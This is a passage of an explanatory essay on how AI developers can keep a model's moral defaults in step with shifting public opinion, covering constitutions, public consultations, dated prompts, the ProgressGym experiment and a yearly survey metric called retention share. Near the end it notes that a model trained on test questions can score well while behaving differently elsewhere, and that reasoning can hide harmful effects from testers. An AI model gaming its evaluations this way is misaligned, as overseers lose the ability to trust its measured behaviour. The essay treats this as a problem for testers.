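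An update can also carry over to questions where it is unwelcome. If a model learns that the practice is acceptable because it harms nobody, it may also become more permissive about related practices on which public opinion has not changed. The developer should therefore test the model on questions where its answers should not change.

The developer's employees decide what these documents contain. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. If models help to write the principles for their successors, they may pass on some of their dated defaults, though the human authors can correct them. On its web page for the document, Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and says that it covers general-access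 models but not all specialised ones.

Both companies have consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and was about as capable. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers to difficult questions. It found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it adopted some changes where they did not.

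In each trial the company chose the participants and the questions and made the final decisions. A single trial also records opinion at only one date. One held in 2021 would have found 60% approval of the invented practice, and the company would have to repeat it to learn that approval had since changed. Similarly, a written code stays the same until somebody with authority amends it, even as people's practice changes.

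### Telling the model about the present

Without changing the model's weights, a business can also add today's date, a local rule or a survey result to the instructions that precede each conversation, or let the model search the web. The extra text costs very little to process, but the business has to supply it for every conversation.

If that text includes the 2026 survey, the model can correctly report that 70% of people approve, but its own verdicts may not change. Similarly, when van Adrichem and colleagues told models of a new year, the models repeated the year but kept their old verb tenses. Telling the model to agree with the majority would probably overcorrect, making it approve every time. Given only a date, the model would have to guess how opinion had moved, and dated prompts have not made models track past changes in opinion well.

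Researchers have studied dated prompts mainly in the other direction, by asking models to ignore what they learned after some earlier date. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote 1,667 questions of three kinds and put them to three models:

| What the model had to set aside | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Who is president of the United States, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
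| A new meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean, as of 2010? | 70.0% |
| The consequences of an event | In which year will Tokyo hold the Olympics, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last example is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the games. The models' usual answer was 2021. They could set aside a fact when a question was directly about it, but they usually failed to adjust other answers that depended on it.

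Models that reason before answering did much better on such consequences. OpenAI's o3 succeeded about half the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 70%, so the 19.2% is a poor guide to the models people use in 2026. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts with a recall step also work better than prompts that ask for the answer directly, most of all on questions about consequences.

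None of these questions is about morals. They also require a model to ignore something it knows, whereas updating its norms to match the public's requires it to draw conclusions from something it has only just read. A fairer test would give a model an account of what has happened since its cutoff and then ask it to judge practices affected by those events.

Clear instructions work better than hints, at least before one-sided training. The models that Dierking and colleagues started with could answer from either side of a value when the prompt described that side and told them to follow it. One-sided training weakened this ability. To find out whether the trained models were refusing or no longer understood the request, the researchers asked them which of two answers expressed the requested view. On most of the questions where the instructions had failed, the models couldn't identify the right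 answer.

This failure was largely reversible. Dierking and colleagues took versions of Llama 3.1 that almost never followed instructions for both sides and trained them briefly to recognise which answer expressed which view. The models then did so on over 90% of new questions and mostly kept their trained default. The recognition questions were worded like the instructions, which may have helped. Even so, a developer who moves a default by further training should check that users can still ask for another view. If they can't, a little more training may fix the problem.

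Supplying current information in the model's context works best for laws and local conventions. A court ruling or a company's dress code has a text that a business can paste in, and it may vary by place. Broad moral opinion is harder to supply, because somebody has to choose the survey and say how the model should use it. Web searches return old pages as well as new ones, and a user could paste in an invented poll showing 95% approval. The closest human parallel is an expert witness who tells a court how people in a district now divide an inheritance, since that evidence applies only to the case at hand and the next court has to hear it again.

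### Learning which way norms move

All these methods start after the public's moral views have changed. *ProgressGym* is an attempt to teach models how those views change over time, so that they can follow the changes more closely or anticipate them.

The developers began with 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text. They use the 18 models as stand-ins for the people of each century. They describe each model's values with 19 scores based on its answers to 5,104 questions. The scores include how strongly the model favours one moral rule over others in a dilemma.

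A second model, which plays the AI system, then learns from the preferences of each century's stand-in, in chronological order. There are three tasks. In the following task, the AI's values should match those of the current century. In the prediction task, they should also match those of later centuries. In the third task, the stand-in for the public also learns from the AI's answers, and the score depends on whether the stand-in's values still move towards those of later centuries.

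The simplest strategy, which the developers call lifelong alignment, is the continual preference learning described above, with new training in every period. The alternatives extrapolate the trend and train the AI on the predicted preferences. Suppose that approval of the invented practice was 52% in 2016, 60% in 2021 and 70% in 2026. A straight line through the last two figures gives 80% for 2031. A curve through all three accounts for the growing increase, from eight points to ten, and gives 82% for 2031 and 96% for 2036. *ProgressGym* extrapolates one century ahead with the straight-line method and two centuries ahead with the curve.

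Extending the trend brought little benefit. On the prediction task, following each century got the best score, 31.7, while the best scores for the straight line and the curve were 31.3 and 30.1. When the influence ran both ways, the curve narrowly beat following, 39.0 to 38.6. The straight line never had the best result on any task. Some combinations also broke the AI's ability to follow instructions, so the developers could not score them. They call the results exploratory.

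The stand-ins are the weakest part of the experiment. Llama 3 had learned from modern text before it saw any from the 13th century, so these are not vintage models, and the developers found that the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Nearly all the text is in English. With one step per century, the method also cannot capture a ten-point change in five years. For that, a developer would need a long run of comparable surveys, though the calculation would then be trivial.

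A more basic objection is that a past trend may not continue. A straight line through American support for the death penalty in 1971 and 1994 gives an impossible 123% for 2026, when the actual figure was 49%. Even capped at 100%, that forecast would be far too high. The curve through the invented figures also gives an impossible result, reaching 112% by 2041.

The scoring also counts any later change as progress. The developers chose this to avoid imposing their own view of which changes were good, but it means a model would score well for anticipating a turn towards cruelty. If the forecast is wrong, the AI pushes people towards a norm they would not otherwise have adopted. Emigrants who keep old norms offer no obvious parallel, since they are not guessing how the homeland's norms will change.

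### Asking the same questions every year

Whichever method developers use, they need to know whether the default has changed and what else changed with it. The direct way to find out is to ask the public and every model in service the same survey questions each year, with the same wording.

For the invented practice, S0 is 60% and S1 is 70%. If further training has brought the model's approval to 67%, then

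retention share = (70 − 67) / (70 − 60) = 0.3

The model now trails by three-tenths of the change since its cutoff. Other outcomes look like this:

| Outcome in 2026 (invented figures) | Model's approval | Retention share |
|---|---|---|
| A downloaded copy that nobody has updated | 60% | 1 |
| Further training that fell slightly short | 67% | 0.3 |
| Stance-distribution matching with α at 0.9 | 77% | −0.7 |
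| One-sided training that overshot | 99% | −2.9 |

A single question gives only a rough estimate. With 1,000 people in each survey and 400 answers from the model, sampling error alone gives the retention share of 0.3 a range of about −0.2 to 0.8. Averaging 25 questions on which opinion had moved as far would narrow the range to between 0.2 and 0.4, if their errors were independent. Questions on which opinion hasn't moved should also be included because, although they have no retention share, they show whether an update has changed answers it should have left alone.

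Kaplan's method for detecting changes in behaviour would work well here. It starts by testing the same model twice, since any difference between the two rounds must be noise. In a study that Kaplan cites, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contradicted their earlier answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. The method uses six wordings of each question, because a model may react to a phrase rather than to the issue, and counts the six as one question in the statistics. On the two small models, it detected shifts of a few percentage points. The testers should also run every question with reasoning on and off, because reasoning hid the effects of the harmful advice so well.

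The tests have to be repeated regularly because companies can change a model without changing its name. Researchers whom Kaplan cites tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The developer should also keep some of the questions out of training. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on situations like those in their test, its score on the test improved but its behaviour in the broader audits did not. A model trained on the survey questions themselves could reach a retention share of zero on all of them and still give the answers of 2021 when a user described the same practice in a story about their family.
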